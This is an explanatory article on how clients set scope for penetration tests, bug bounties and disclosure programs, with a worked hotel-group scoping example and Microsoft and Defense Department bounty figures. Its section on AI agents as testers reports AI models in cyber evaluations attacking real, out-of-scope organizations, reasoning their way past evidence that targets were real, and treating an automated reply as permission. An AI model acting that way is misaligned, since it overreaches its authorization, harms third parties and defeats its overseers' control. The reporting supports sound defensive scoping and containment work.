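# Client-defined scope in penetration testing and bug bounty programs, and its lessons for testing AI systems

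## What scope means in a security test

A security test is an authorized attempt to find out how someone could break into a computer system. The client, the organization that commissions or invites the test, almost always limits which systems the testers may attack, what methods they may use, how far they may go once inside, and when they must stop. These limits are called the scope. Companies that build AI models set similar limits on outsiders who probe those models, and much of the vocabulary comes from computer security.

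### Four kinds of test

A penetration test is a time-limited attempt by hired testers to break into agreed systems. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes testers who imitate real attacks and mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. The client pays for the test and sets its scope, usually in discussion with the testing firm. The report goes first to the client's staff, such as the chief information security officer and the managers who own the systems. It may need several versions, because officials who check compliance with federal security law want different information than engineers do.

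NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* collects seven definitions from different publications, and only three mention that testers work under "specific constraints". The definition in the 2008 manual omits them. A customer who hears that a supplier has had a penetration test could easily have in mind a definition without constraints.

A red team imitates a real attacker pursuing a goal, such as reaching the payroll records, instead of checking a list of systems. NIST's *red team exercise* glossary entry describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organization's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. The attempt may include deceiving staff by email, by telephone or in conversation, according to the NIST guidance in ATO Pathways' *CA 8.2*. The client defines the test by filling in a blank for "organization-defined red team exercises" in the requirement from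 NIST's catalogue of security controls, which is quoted in SPARTA, a database of threats to space systems. The client also pays for the test, and its senior managers and defenders read the result. Sometimes only the managers know about the exercise beforehand, because upper management can approve a covert test without telling the IT staff.

NIST describes the outcome of a red-team exercise as a "comprehensive assessment", which seems too generous because a team that reaches its goal along one path has little reason to try the others. Scarfone and colleagues say that covert testing in general does not check every control, find every weakness or cover every system.

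A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules. The client hires nobody in advance and pays only for results. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order to federal agencies, that money attracts people who might not otherwise look but may also bring more low-quality reports. Clients frequently use a commercial platform, whose staff do the triage, the first review that decides whether a report is valid, in scope and urgent. So the first person to read a report often works for neither the client nor the finder. In a bounty on CISA's own shared platform, the agency under test sets the scope and duration and funds the payouts (CISA, *VDP Platform FAQ*, 2025). The platform's role includes helping the agency write the scope and publish a table of rewards (CISA,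 *VDP Platform Bug Bounty Fact Sheet*, 2025).

A vulnerability disclosure program is a standing channel for reporting flaws, usually without payment. The organization publishes a policy that sets out which systems outsiders may examine and how, and its security staff, or a platform's, read the reports. The finder may also publish the flaw, and CISA forbids federal agencies to restrict this beyond requesting a reasonable time to respond. CISA let each agency start with a single internet-accessible system in scope but required it to include all of them within two years. HackerOne, which runs both kinds of program, notes in *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* that disclosure programs allow a wider scope, while bounties usually have set targets with tiers of reward. One would expect this difference, since adding a system costs less when the organization doesn't pay for reports.

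### The parts of a scope

Suppose a ferry company that sells tickets on its website wants a penetration test. It has to decide which assets the testers may attack, and can list them as internet addresses, ranges of addresses or domain names. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a separate list of exclusions, the systems that testers must leave alone. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which draws on the experience of working testers, gives more detail. Under PTES, the client should settle, for instance, whether a firewall between the testers and the website is itself a target.

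Scope also covers methods. The ferry company might allow password guessing but forbid fake emails to its ticket clerks. Clients often forbid testers to deceive staff or launch denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The US government's .gov registry bans both in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, along with physical entry to offices. The Justice Department's framework for disclosure programs gives the usual reason, which is that such attacks can disrupt normal operations. A plan for hired testers can be much more detailed. If the testers will crack passwords, Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to state how the testers will get the password files.

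Depth of exploitation is how far testers go after they find a way in. Under PTES, clients decide beforehand whether a tester who enters a machine should search it for further weaknesses, try to take full control of it, or attack the passwords stored there. PTES also suggests ways to prove access without reading anyone's data, such as a screenshot of a database's structure. A test can stop just before a step that would do damage and still show the client that the damage was possible.

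The client also chooses what accounts and knowledge to give the testers. Testers start with little more than the target addresses if they are imitating an outsider, or with an ordinary login and whatever an employee would know if they are imitating a dishonest employee. When a test includes both, Scarfone and colleagues put the outsider test first, because testers who already have inside knowledge can't realistically imitate an outsider. Realism is not always worth the money, though, and PTES advises that a client may get more from testers who have full or partial information about the system than from testers who have none.

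Finally, the scope sets a start date, an end date, and sometimes permitted hours. These limits may narrow a test as much as any exclusion does. Scarfone and colleagues write that tests often have a narrow scope because resources, particularly time, are limited.

The rules of engagement put the limits in writing, and the 2008 manual includes a template for them. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* glossary entry defines them as "detailed guidelines and constraints regarding the execution of information security testing". The client and the testers agree on them before the test starts, and in NIST's definition they also give the team "authority to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions". A tester who goes beyond them can no longer cite them as permission. PTES separates scope from rules of engagement more sharply than most documents do. Scope covers what the testers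 attack, and the rules of engagement cover how they attack it. In ordinary use the two overlap, and a ban on phishing limits the scope just as leaving an address off the target list does.

### Four meanings of "out of scope"

"Out of scope" can mean at least four things: the tester may not touch the system, the program will not pay for the flaw, the owner will not fix the flaw, or the report does not mention it. Much confusion comes from assuming that one of these implies the others.

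Suppose a customer logged in to the ferry company's website can change the booking number in the browser's address bar and see the name, telephone number and travel dates on somebody else's booking. A researcher discovers this flaw by logging in to one of her own two accounts and opening the other account's booking.

She had permission to do that, because the company's policy lists the booking site and lets researchers experiment on accounts they control. Opening a stranger's booking for a more vivid demonstration would have gone past the permitted depth. She will not be paid, because the company rewards only flaws that expose card details or let an attacker take over an account. The company still fixes the flaw within a week, because it does not want its passengers' travel dates exposed. The flaw does not appear in the recent penetration test report that the company's insurer holds, because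 the company hired those testers to examine the payment pages and they never opened a booking.

Touching this flaw and repairing it were in scope, but the report and payment for it were out of scope. No one behaved badly or made a mistake.

Suppose instead that the flaw is on a server belonging to a contractor who handles bookings for several ferry lines. The researcher would then not be allowed to test it. Under the standard wording in CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, any service the policy does not expressly list, including connected services, is "excluded from scope" and may not be tested. Yet the flaw is just as real, and fixing it matters to more people. The same template directs finders to report flaws in a vendor's systems to the vendor. The British government's *Penetration testing* (2016) gives similar advice for an organization's own tests, telling service teams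 to report flaws that affect other organizations to the security lead there or to the National Cyber Security Centre.

Official statistics also mix up the different meanings. CISA asks agencies to count the reports they judge "valid", which it explains with the example "in scope and not false-positive". On that reading, an accurate report about an unlisted system doesn't count as valid. The count is a reasonable way to measure how an agency handles its own queue, but it would be a poor measure of how many real flaws outsiders had found.

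Of the four, the gap in the report is the easiest to overlook. When a client refuses to pay for a finding or repair it, the finder knows and can argue. The insurer reading about the payment pages has no one to ask. If the report doesn't state its limits, the insurer cannot tell whether the testers examined the booking pages and found no problems or never looked at them.

### Whose interests diverge

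The ferry company's story already contains most of the parties to a security test, and they want different things from it.

The client wants a security test to find its weaknesses at an affordable price, without causing an outage during a busy period such as the holiday season. It may also want a clean report to show to others. These goals are partly compatible, but a client that mainly needs the clean report has a motive to leave its weakest systems out of scope.

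Testers' need to earn a living can conflict with their wish to find flaws. PTES gives the example of a client that offers $100,000 for tests of one hundred internet addresses, or $1,000 each. If another client asks for a test of one business-critical application at the same rate, the firm receives $1,000 for far more work than a typical address requires. PTES says this motivates testers "to do a less than complete job". PTES also reminds firms that existing customers are the best source of future work, which is sensible advice but gives testers little reason to dispute the scope with a client. Bug bounty hunters have a different incentive, because they earn nothing for finding flaws in a system that the reward table leaves out, however weak it is.

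A bug bounty platform's triager works through a queue of reports using the client's published rules. The triager can decide that a report is out of scope much faster than that the flaw isn't serious, because judging seriousness may require trying to reproduce the flaw.

A third-party owner, such as the contractor with the booking server, did not ask to be tested. PTES warns testers that a client's permission does not cover its providers, because clients "do not speak for their third party providers". It also warns that a cloud company's machines may hold many other organizations' data. Scarfone and colleagues say that the owner of a third-party network usually has to consent in writing. The owner wants to avoid being attacked by strangers and to hear about any flaw they come across.

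The remaining party is the relying party, meaning anyone other than the client who uses the result, whether an insurer, a customer, a regulator or the public. Relying parties usually care about the whole system, and whether a criminal could reach the passengers' data by any route. They are also the least likely to be at the meeting where the client and tester agree on the scope.

### The party under test chooses where the test looks

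The central problem with client-defined scope is that the organization whose security is in question decides what gets tested, but attackers are not bound by that decision. Scarfone and colleagues write that testers run short of time and avoid techniques that might disrupt a system, while attackers take as long as they need and use whatever works. Attackers can also choose another way in. PTES notes that a test of a hosted website will only cover flaws in the web application, and that weaknesses in the underlying infrastructure "may still provide an avenue to compromise the application".

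Clients still have reason to set the scope, because somebody has to give permission for each system and a client can give it only for its own. PTES reports that some clients would prefer to give no list and let the testers discover the network as an attacker would. PTES agrees that this would be ideal but advises against it, because testers who guess at the boundaries could accidentally break into a hospital or a government agency. Official advice still leaves the choice of scope to the client. In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK told software makers and online services to publish policies that define the testing scope and the prohibited actions, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.

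A scope document can look the same whether the reasons for a limit are good or bad. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of excluding a payroll database that the organization considers too critical for a particular type of testing. That may be a responsible decision, since a crash could leave the staff unpaid. But a thief would also consider the database important, and an organization that knew the database was badly protected, and did not want this in writing, could give the same reason for excluding it.

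## Setting the scope and writing the rules of engagement

A client can make its scope easier for outsiders to judge by settling it in a fixed order and recording the reason for each decision. If it excludes its payroll database without giving a reason, for example, an outsider can't tell whether the exclusion is justified. The client first decides what question the test must answer, then lists its systems, confirms who owns them, and chooses targets and exclusions. Finally, it sets the methods, testing hours, contacts, and a procedure for changes, and collects the signatures.

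Two of the fullest public guides to this work are old. NIST published the manual by Scarfone and colleagues in September 2008 and does not seem to have revised it. The PTES chapter on scoping is undated, but it cites an edition of an incident-handling guide that NIST has since replaced. Testers still use both guides, which are among the references in *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), a guide that the US General Services Administration (GSA) uses for its own systems and has revised seven times. The advice about agreements between people still holds, but details about particular providers need checking.

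### The question and the list of systems

Suppose a hotel group has 200 hosts (machines) reachable from the internet and a budget for 20 tester-days. It first has to decide what it wants to learn. The PTES questionnaire for clients begins with why they want the test and whether a compliance rule requires it. Its question for business managers is more useful: what information would put the organization at greatest risk if someone exposed, corrupted or deleted it? The hotel group's managers might name the passport scans that guests upload before they arrive.

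A penetration test can address a specific question such as "Could a stranger on the internet get our guests' passport scans?", whereas "Are we secure?" is too vague to guide anyone. Testers who get the scans have proved that it is possible, but if they fail, they have shown only that they didn't manage to in the time they had. As GSA notes, penetration tests are not exhaustive and cannot prove that a system has no vulnerabilities.

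PTES advises clients not to make compliance the main goal of a test, even when compliance is why they are paying for it. This seems right, because a hotel group that tests only what the card companies require could pass every year without learning whether its guests' passport data is secure. PTES also suggests that a client with a very immature security program should often start with a vulnerability analysis, a cheaper search for weaknesses, instead of a full penetration test.

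The list of systems should include all 200 hosts, even those the group doesn't expect to test, so that the group can record a reason for each exclusion. System administrators know things about these machines that managers don't. PTES suggests asking them which systems tend to crash, which ones the client doesn't own, how long repairs usually take and when staff last restored a backup. If staff have never restored one, the group should probably try it before testing begins.

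Scarfone and colleagues recommend then ranking the systems by how much harm a breach would cause and how long ago each was last tested. A moderately important system that is overdue for a test may go ahead of a very important one that was tested recently.

### Confirming who owns each system

A client's list may contain a mistyped address, or one that the client gave up and a hospital now uses. Scarfone and colleagues therefore want testers to check, before testing begins, that every public address on the list belongs to the client, and they suggest using the public registration records for internet names and addresses.

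Registration records don't always show who owns a system, because one company may own a website's name and another the machine that runs it. Under PTES, testers ask separately in the scoping meeting about the email server, the hardware under the web servers, the firewall and the server that translates names into addresses. Many companies pay someone else to run at least one of these. The internet provider may also have rules about testing. A security company that monitors the client's network usually needs a warning, unless the client wants to measure how quickly that company responds.

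The guides' information on cloud providers' rules is dated. PTES describes a request form that testers must complete before scanning any host on Amazon's cloud. GSA's guide, written years later, mentions Amazon's approval in connection with stress tests, which put a system under heavy load. A tester should read the provider's current terms instead of relying on either document.

PTES also makes each tester personally responsible for checking the law in every country where a target is located, on the grounds that the tester will have to answer for any violation. That is a lot to ask of someone whose expertise is technical, so a client with servers in several countries should expect to pay for a lawyer.

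In the hotel group's case, suppose the check shows that suppliers run 12 of the 200 hosts. The scope document should record who owns each host, how someone confirmed the ownership, and the date they did so.

### Listed systems, attacker goals or an assumed break-in

The group owns the other 188 hosts and can build its scope around them in three ways.

The client could list the hosts that testers may attack. A list makes the permission clear and the price predictable. It also shows readers of the results which machines the testers examined, and lets the client repeat the test next year. But testers must not attack an unlisted host, even if they see an easy route to sensitive data on it, such as passports.

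Alternatively, the group could set a goal, such as obtaining the passport scan of an invented guest by any route through the 188 hosts. PTES says that every penetration test should have such a goal and that the purpose is not to find unpatched machines. A goal lets testers go where the defenses look weakest and combine small flaws, and senior managers are more likely to care about a stolen passport scan than about a list of outdated software. But testers who reach the passport scans on the third day may leave most of the other hosts unexamined. Testers with a goal also still need a list of the group's machines.

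The third option assumes that the break-in has already happened. The testers start with a receptionist's laptop and login and see how far they get. GSA's guide describes internal tests like this, in which testers act as a trusted insider or an attacker who has already got through the outer defenses. Starting inside saves the days that testers might otherwise spend getting in, and receptionists don't have to be sent fake emails. This is a sensible choice for an organization with thousands of employees, where someone will eventually give a password to a criminal. But it does not show how hard it is to get in, and managers may dismiss an alarming result because the testers were given a password.

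The report on such a test should state whether the testers started as an ordinary employee or as an administrator, because the result is hard to interpret otherwise.

A goal would probably serve the hotel group best for its question about passports. The group might still choose a list if a travel agency that sells its rooms wants to know exactly which hosts the testers examined. That choice is defensible, but the group would get a less complete answer to its own question.

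### Reasons for exclusions

Clients exclude systems for at least six reasons: someone else owns the system, it is fragile, it holds personal data, the budget is too small, the client already knows about a weakness, or the result would be embarrassing. Some of these reasons justify changing how the testers work on a system instead of excluding it. The testers could attack a copy, work at a quiet hour, or work alongside an observer, such as an engineer who can halt the test and restart the machine.

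None of these helps when someone else owns the system. The owner has to consent, and until then exclusion is the only proper choice.

The alternatives work best when the concern is that a system is fragile. If a technique is likely to crash a system, Scarfone and colleagues recommend using it on a similarly configured system that isn't in live use, or restricting it to off-hours. They also give the main argument against copies, which is that a copy usually differs from the original in some way, so testers can miss flaws. GSA took this seriously enough to require, in its first revision in 2012, that penetration tests take place on live systems so that the results would reflect the real risks. Testers can reconcile the two positions by doing most of the work on the live system and keeping the few steps that might crash it for the copy. If the client mainly fears disruption, testing off-hours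 is better than testing a copy, and an observer can shorten any outage. A server that crashes when scanned is also a finding in itself, since a criminal could scan it at any time.

When a test could expose personal data, such as card numbers, to people who have no right to see it, Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing a copy of the system filled with invented records. Scheduling the test for quiet hours does not reduce this risk. A client employee acting as an observer can help by opening the record and confirming that the testers reached it, so that the testers never see its contents.

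A small budget is a legitimate reason to narrow the scope, and often the main one. Scarfone and colleagues advise organizations that lack the resources for a planned test to find more or consider reducing the scope, perhaps by taking a sample. They write that port scanning a small sample of hosts, which checks what services each one offers, may be nearly as effective as scanning thousands, especially if the hosts are centrally managed and configured alike. This is less clearly true of a penetration test, where the flaw may be in the one machine that was configured differently.

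A client that already knows about a weakness may not want to pay testers to rediscover it. Scarfone and colleagues say an organization can either delay a test until it has fixed the weaknesses it suspects or test sooner to confirm them. Giving the testers a list of the flaws the client has already documented, as PTES suggests, is better than excluding the affected system. The system stays in scope, and the testers can look for other flaws and find out what an attacker could do with the known ones.

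Clients don't list embarrassment as a reason for excluding a system, but offering alternatives to exclusion can help reveal it. A client that calls a server too fragile to test, then turns down testing on a copy, testing at a quiet hour, and having an engineer in the room, may have some other reason. The refusal is far from proof, since building a copy can be expensive and engineers are busy, but it ought to go into the exclusion log along with the reason.

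### Methods, hours, contacts and signatures

Next the client and testers agree on methods. If the testers may deceive staff, PTES calls for the client to approve the cover stories in writing, because many lures that work well for criminals involve pornography or drugs and would be unacceptable in an office. The rules should also state whether the client's defenders may block the testers' addresses if they notice the test. Blocking makes sense if the test is partly meant to measure how well the defenders respond, but it mostly wastes time if the aim is to examine 40 hosts in 20 days.

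The best hours for testing depend on when the system is least busy. A hotel's door-key server is probably least busy between check-out and check-in, while its booking site may be quietest before dawn. Testing at night also changes what the client learns, because it measures the response of the people on duty at that hour.

The PTES contact list includes every tester and their manager, two technical contacts and one senior manager at the client, and two technical contacts at each target organization, which may not be the client. Each person should have two means of contact that work at any hour, if possible. A help desk number is enough only if someone answers it all night. At least one person at the target must also know when the tests take place, or its staff may mistake them for an attack and wake managers to report it. PTES also recommends a short daily meeting.

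The work will change during the test. Under PTES, both sides must sign a new statement of work for anything outside the original scope, which is billed at an hourly rate already set in the contract. This rule is mainly meant to protect testing firms from unpaid work and legal disputes. PTES doesn't discuss what happens when a client removes a system from the scope, but the same procedure should apply. A client may have a good reason to withdraw a server on the day the testers start to make progress with it, but the travel agency would want to know about the withdrawal.

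PTES also adds 20 percent to the estimated time, because networks go down and serious findings lead to meetings. For the hotel group, this means reserving four days on top of the 20. Under PTES, billing for idle time is unethical, and testers should give the client something useful in exchange for unused days. At half a day per host, four days would cover eight more hosts, so the group might as well agree now which eight to test next.

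The last step is a signed permission to test, which states the scope. The version in PTES, which was written by experienced testers, also warns that testing can make systems unstable and frees the testers from liability for crashes. Scarfone and colleagues, in a manual for government agencies, say instead that a client should ask outside testers to assume some of the risk, and that the testers may be responsible for damage. The contract therefore has to specify who is liable. Scarfone and colleagues also make outside testers responsible for keeping a signed copy of the plan that includes every update.

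PTES observes that the scoping meeting often happens after the client has signed the contract. The scope then has to fit a price that is already set. The hotel group is in this position because it settled on 20 days before anyone had counted the hosts.

### A scope for 200 hosts

If each host takes half a day, 20 tester-days are enough for 40 hosts, a fifth of the total. The group could draw all 40 at random, but some hosts matter much more than others. It decides to test every host that handles bookings, guest accounts or staff logins, and to sample the rest. The scope table might look like this:

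| Group of hosts | Total | Tested | Choice and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and payment | 12 | 12 | All. Testers alter bookings only on a copy with invented guests |
| Staff email and remote access | 8 | 8 | All. No deception of staff |
| Guest accounts | 6 | 6 | All. Testers use only accounts they created |
| Old marketing sites | 24 | 8 | Testers draw the sample at random |
| Hotel websites, one shared design | 130 | 4 | Testers draw the sample at random |
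| Door-key servers | 8 | 2 | 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. only, with an engineer present |
| Supplier-run hosts | 12 | 0 | Excluded |
| **Total** | **200** | **40** | |

The sampling is deliberately uneven. The 130 hotel websites share a design and a maintenance team, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, and testing four may be enough to find it. Different agencies built the marketing sites over many years, so each one the testers skip could have a different flaw. The testers draw the samples themselves because the group's staff could otherwise leave out the sites they were worried about without writing down an exclusion.

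The exclusion log accounts for the remaining 160 hosts and for one excluded method:

| Left out | Hosts | Reason | What the group does instead | Approved by | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-run hosts | 12 | Suppliers have not consented | Requests consent and the suppliers' own test reports | Head of purchasing | 30 days |
| Hotel websites outside the sample | 126 | Budget | Scans them automatically and applies any fix to all 130 | Head of IT | Next test |
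| Marketing sites outside the sample | 16 | Budget | Scans them automatically and shuts down those nobody needs | Head of marketing | 60 days |
| Door-key servers outside the sample | 6 | Fragile | Adds them to the next test if the first two stay up | Head of operations | Next test |
| Deception of staff | n/a | Budget | Plans a test that starts from a receptionist's login | Head of security | Next year |

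The automated scans fit the advice of Scarfone and colleagues, who recommend regular scanning with an occasional penetration test between scans. Scans are much shallower than a tester's half-day, so the log shouldn't list those hosts as tested. A clean result on the 40 hosts would be weak evidence about the other 160, and one can estimate how weak.

The group should also compare the log with its original question, because excluding even 12 of 200 hosts can matter. Suppose one of the 12 supplier-run hosts is the server to which guests upload their passport scans. Then the test can't answer the question the group is paying for, however well the testers do. The group can postpone the test until the supplier consents, or go ahead and tell the travel agency that the testers never examined the passport server.

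### AI agents as testers

A human tester who finds an unexpected system can stop and call someone, but clients increasingly also have to plan for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. The scope should state whether testers may use AI agents. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, covered 590 programs on the HackerOne platform. Only 2 expressly allowed automated testing, 131 banned it, 198 discouraged or restricted it, and 259 did not mention it. The counts are rough because pwnkit sorted the policies by keyword and has not published its data.

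Mistakes in a scope are more dangerous when AI agents carry out the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to be attacking fictional companies in a closed simulation. They had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs a model attacked the real company instead, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had not noticed anything.

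Searching for the fictional company's name would probably have revealed the clash, and trying to open an outside website from the test machines would have shown that the simulation wasn't closed. Anthropic itself lists carefully checking every internet connection before the run as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look, and Anthropic thought a clearly stated scope would probably have kept them off the internet. Later evidence suggests that a written scope helps less than one would hope. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and revised its earlier view that the models had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It now thought their reasoning was biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic then recreated one of the exercises as a simulation in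 which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5, a model from one of the incidents, took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found something similar that month with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed attacks on simulated out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for one older model and none for another. It still occasionally did so after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model often asked for permission first, but an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. An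 agent's contact list therefore needs to include a person who can refuse such requests.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. So the percentages don't predict how often a commercial testing tool will leave its scope, but they do show that a client shouldn't rely on instructions alone. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck said that authorization has to be in the infrastructure, with outgoing connections blocked by default. For the hotel group, the agent's machine would then be able to connect only to the 40 agreed hosts.

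Someone should also test the block before the run by trying to get past it, because even specialists make mistakes when they set up a network. AISI built a simulated company network with help from a security firm, and two OpenAI models reached their assigned goal in every completed run. But a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

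## What a test misses when the client sets its limits

The hotel group's test leaves 160 of its 200 hosts unexamined, and the worry is that the serious flaws are on those 160. Microsoft and the US Defense Department have both widened the scope of their programs for outside researchers, and public counts of the reports they received afterwards give some evidence of whether that worry is justified.

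### Microsoft's "In Scope by Default"

Until December 2025, each product or service eligible for Microsoft's bug bounty programs had its own defined scope. That month Tom Gallagher, vice president of engineering at the company's Security Response Center, announced a new policy at the Black Hat Europe security conference. He explained in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* that all of Microsoft's online services are now in scope by default, including new services as soon as they launch.

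The policy also covers code that Microsoft didn't write. If a critical flaw in a commercial or open-source component has a "direct and demonstrable impact" on a Microsoft online service, the finder can earn a bounty. Microsoft promises to do whatever it takes to fix the flaw.

Gallagher argues that attackers don't care who owns the code they exploit, and that flaws often emerge "at the seams where components interact". Suppose a hotel's booking site passes each guest's name to a separate program that prints confirmations, and each program's developers assume that the other program checks the names for hidden commands. A tester whose scope covers only one of the programs could reasonably report no flaw in it, because the problem appears only when someone sends a malicious name through both.

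"In scope" in this policy mostly concerns payment, which is narrower than the slogan suggests. According to Microsoft's *From points to payouts* (2026), the company used to pay bounties only for select products and services, but it gave points toward a public ranking of researchers for every valuable report. Before December 2025, a researcher who found a flaw in an unlisted product could therefore report it and get some credit. Microsoft's rules of engagement still apply under the new policy, and Microsoft cannot authorize anyone to attack another company's servers, but a researcher can study an open-source component on her own computer.

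### What the first results add up to

Since the change, Microsoft has received more than 300 additional reports and awarded more than $800,000 for flaws that its earlier rules would not have rewarded, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. From July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, Microsoft awarded over $20 million in total and received 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reports that the $20 million includes the $800,000.

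Simple division gives the newly eligible flaws about 4 percent of the money and 12 percent of the reports. Both figures need correcting.

The policy was in force for only about six and a half of the twelve months. If reports and payments had arrived evenly through the year, about 1,370 reports and $10.8 million would have fallen within that period, and the shares would rise to 22 percent of reports and 7 percent of the money. But ITPro notes that submissions increased in the second half of the year, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower.

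The other correction lowers the share of reports, perhaps by a lot. The 300 are reports that Microsoft received and may include some it rejected, while the 2,531 are only those it judged eligible. The $800,000 works out to about $2,700 for each of the 300, compared with about $7,900 per eligible report for the whole year. Since the policy targets critical flaws, which should pay well, Microsoft probably rejected many of the 300. If it paid for only about 100, the average award would match the year's average, and the newly eligible flaws would make up about 4 percent of the year's eligible reports.

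eSecurity Planet attributes the surge in payouts partly to the wider scope. That seems to give the policy too much credit, since $800,000 is only about a quarter of the $3 million increase over the previous year. Microsoft's hacking competition, Zero Day Quest, explains almost as much of it. The company awarded more than $1.6 million there in 2025, according to Microsoft (2025), and $2.3 million in 2026. Many more people were also looking. The number of researchers who earned a bounty rose from 344 to 562, and Microsoft linked the later growth in reports partly to their use of AI.

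So Microsoft thought some flaws outside the old scopes were worth paying for, but they were a small part of what outsiders found. We can't tell from this whether the newly eligible systems were safer or weaker than the old ones, because nobody has published how much time researchers spent on each. The early count may be high because the easiest flaws were still there to find, or low because people who have studied one product for years need time to learn another.

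Microsoft's old scope was also already very wide. In 2025 its bounties covered Windows, Xbox, the Edge browser, the Azure cloud service and much else, and the company had just added more of its security and workplace products. The effect of widening that scope is therefore a poor guide to what a client misses when it tests a fifth of its machines.

### The Defense Department's wider scope

The US Defense Department made a similar change almost five years before Microsoft. Its vulnerability disclosure program opened in 2016 and covered public websites. In January 2021 the department extended it to all its publicly accessible information systems, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page. The new categories included email servers, industrial control equipment, internet telephones and VPNs.

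The DoD Cyber Crime Center, which runs the department's vulnerability disclosure program, received 11,749 reports in 2021 and judged 5,585 of them actionable. In the center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Annual Report* for that year, its executive director attributes all 11,749 to the program's extension beyond websites and applications. The same document counts only 525 reports, or 4.5 percent, outside that traditional category, which is a better measure of what the extension added. The number of real flaws was probably lower, because the 525 includes every report received.

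To allow a longer comparison, the table combines the annual report with the latest running totals in the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026), which lists 58,981 reports since the launch, 31,835 of them actionable. The monthly figures are averages calculated from the totals.

| Period | Scope | Reports a month | Actionable a month | Actionable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2016 to Dec. 2020 | Public websites | 520 | 330 | 65% |
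| 2021 | All publicly accessible systems | 980 | 470 | 48% |
| Jan. 2022 to Feb. 2026 | All publicly accessible systems | 440 | 200 | 45% |

Reports nearly doubled in 2021, but actionable ones rose by only about 40 percent. The 525 reports about other kinds of system averaged roughly 44 a month, or a tenth of the increase. Nearly all the rest concerned websites and applications, most of which outsiders could presumably have tested before. The wider scope may have increased reports indirectly, since researchers no longer had to work out whether an address counted as a website, or the program may have become better known. After 2021 the monthly average fell below its old level despite the wider scope, perhaps because the department had fixed the easy flaws or researchers had lost interest.

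Small numbers can still include serious flaws. The critical and high-severity findings from the program's most successful researchers included unpatched Cisco network devices. In August 2019, before the scope extension, researchers reported 129 critical flaws in the department's Pulse Secure VPNs, though most were probably the same flaw on different machines. VPN equipment often has a web login page, so the program may have treated it as a website. But on a strict reading of the old scope, researchers would have had no permission to test some of the department's most dangerous systems.

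The 2021 reports also offer some support for Gallagher's point about seams. More than 450 of them concerned a weakness connected with Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for their owners. One customer's web address could display content from someone else, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser under a trusted name. The Defense Department owned the names, but Akamai ran the delivery network and began rolling out a fix in August. A scope limited to the department's own machines could easily have missed this weakness, although the program accepted reports about it as website flaws.

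Even this program has an edge. The center notes that it could not always accept reports about software that other companies host.

### Excluded, untested or missed

Neither set of counts shows how often clients leave weak systems out of scope. Measuring that would require comparing a client's scope with its full list of systems, as auditors have done at the US Department of Commerce. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (November 2025) reported that the department's disclosure program still left out some internet-accessible systems, although CISA's deadline for including them all had passed.

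The department had included 64 websites in its scope and left out 22 others that it owned or operated, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. If those 86 were all its websites, it had left out about a quarter of them. The auditors also criticized the department for restricting the tools that researchers could use, so outsiders may have tested even the 64 listed sites less thoroughly. The department agreed to revise its scope.

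The 22 sites may have been secure, but a researcher who noticed something odd on one of them had no permission to look further, which would not have stopped a criminal. It also matters whether the department decided to omit these sites or lost track of them. An old scope list can exclude a new website by accident, which is a good reason to include new services automatically, as Microsoft now does.

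A break-in is better evidence than an audit that a system really was weak, but it takes more work to connect it to the scope. Suppose a thief steals guest records from the hotel group through one of its old marketing sites. If the group knew about the site and told the testers to leave it alone, its choice of scope is partly to blame. But there are several other ways to arrive at the same theft:

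- The group never commissioned a test.
- The group had forgotten that it owned the site, so nobody made any decision about it.
- The site was eligible, but the testers drew other sites in their sample.
- The testers examined the site and overlooked the flaw.
- The testers reported the flaw, and the group failed to fix it.

The first three cases and a deliberate exclusion all leave a system untested, but they need different remedies. A group that forgets its own websites needs a better inventory, and giving someone else control of the scope won't help much if that person works from the same incomplete list. To attribute a breach to client-defined scope, an investigator needs the scope document and the exclusion log from the last test, but companies seldom publish either.

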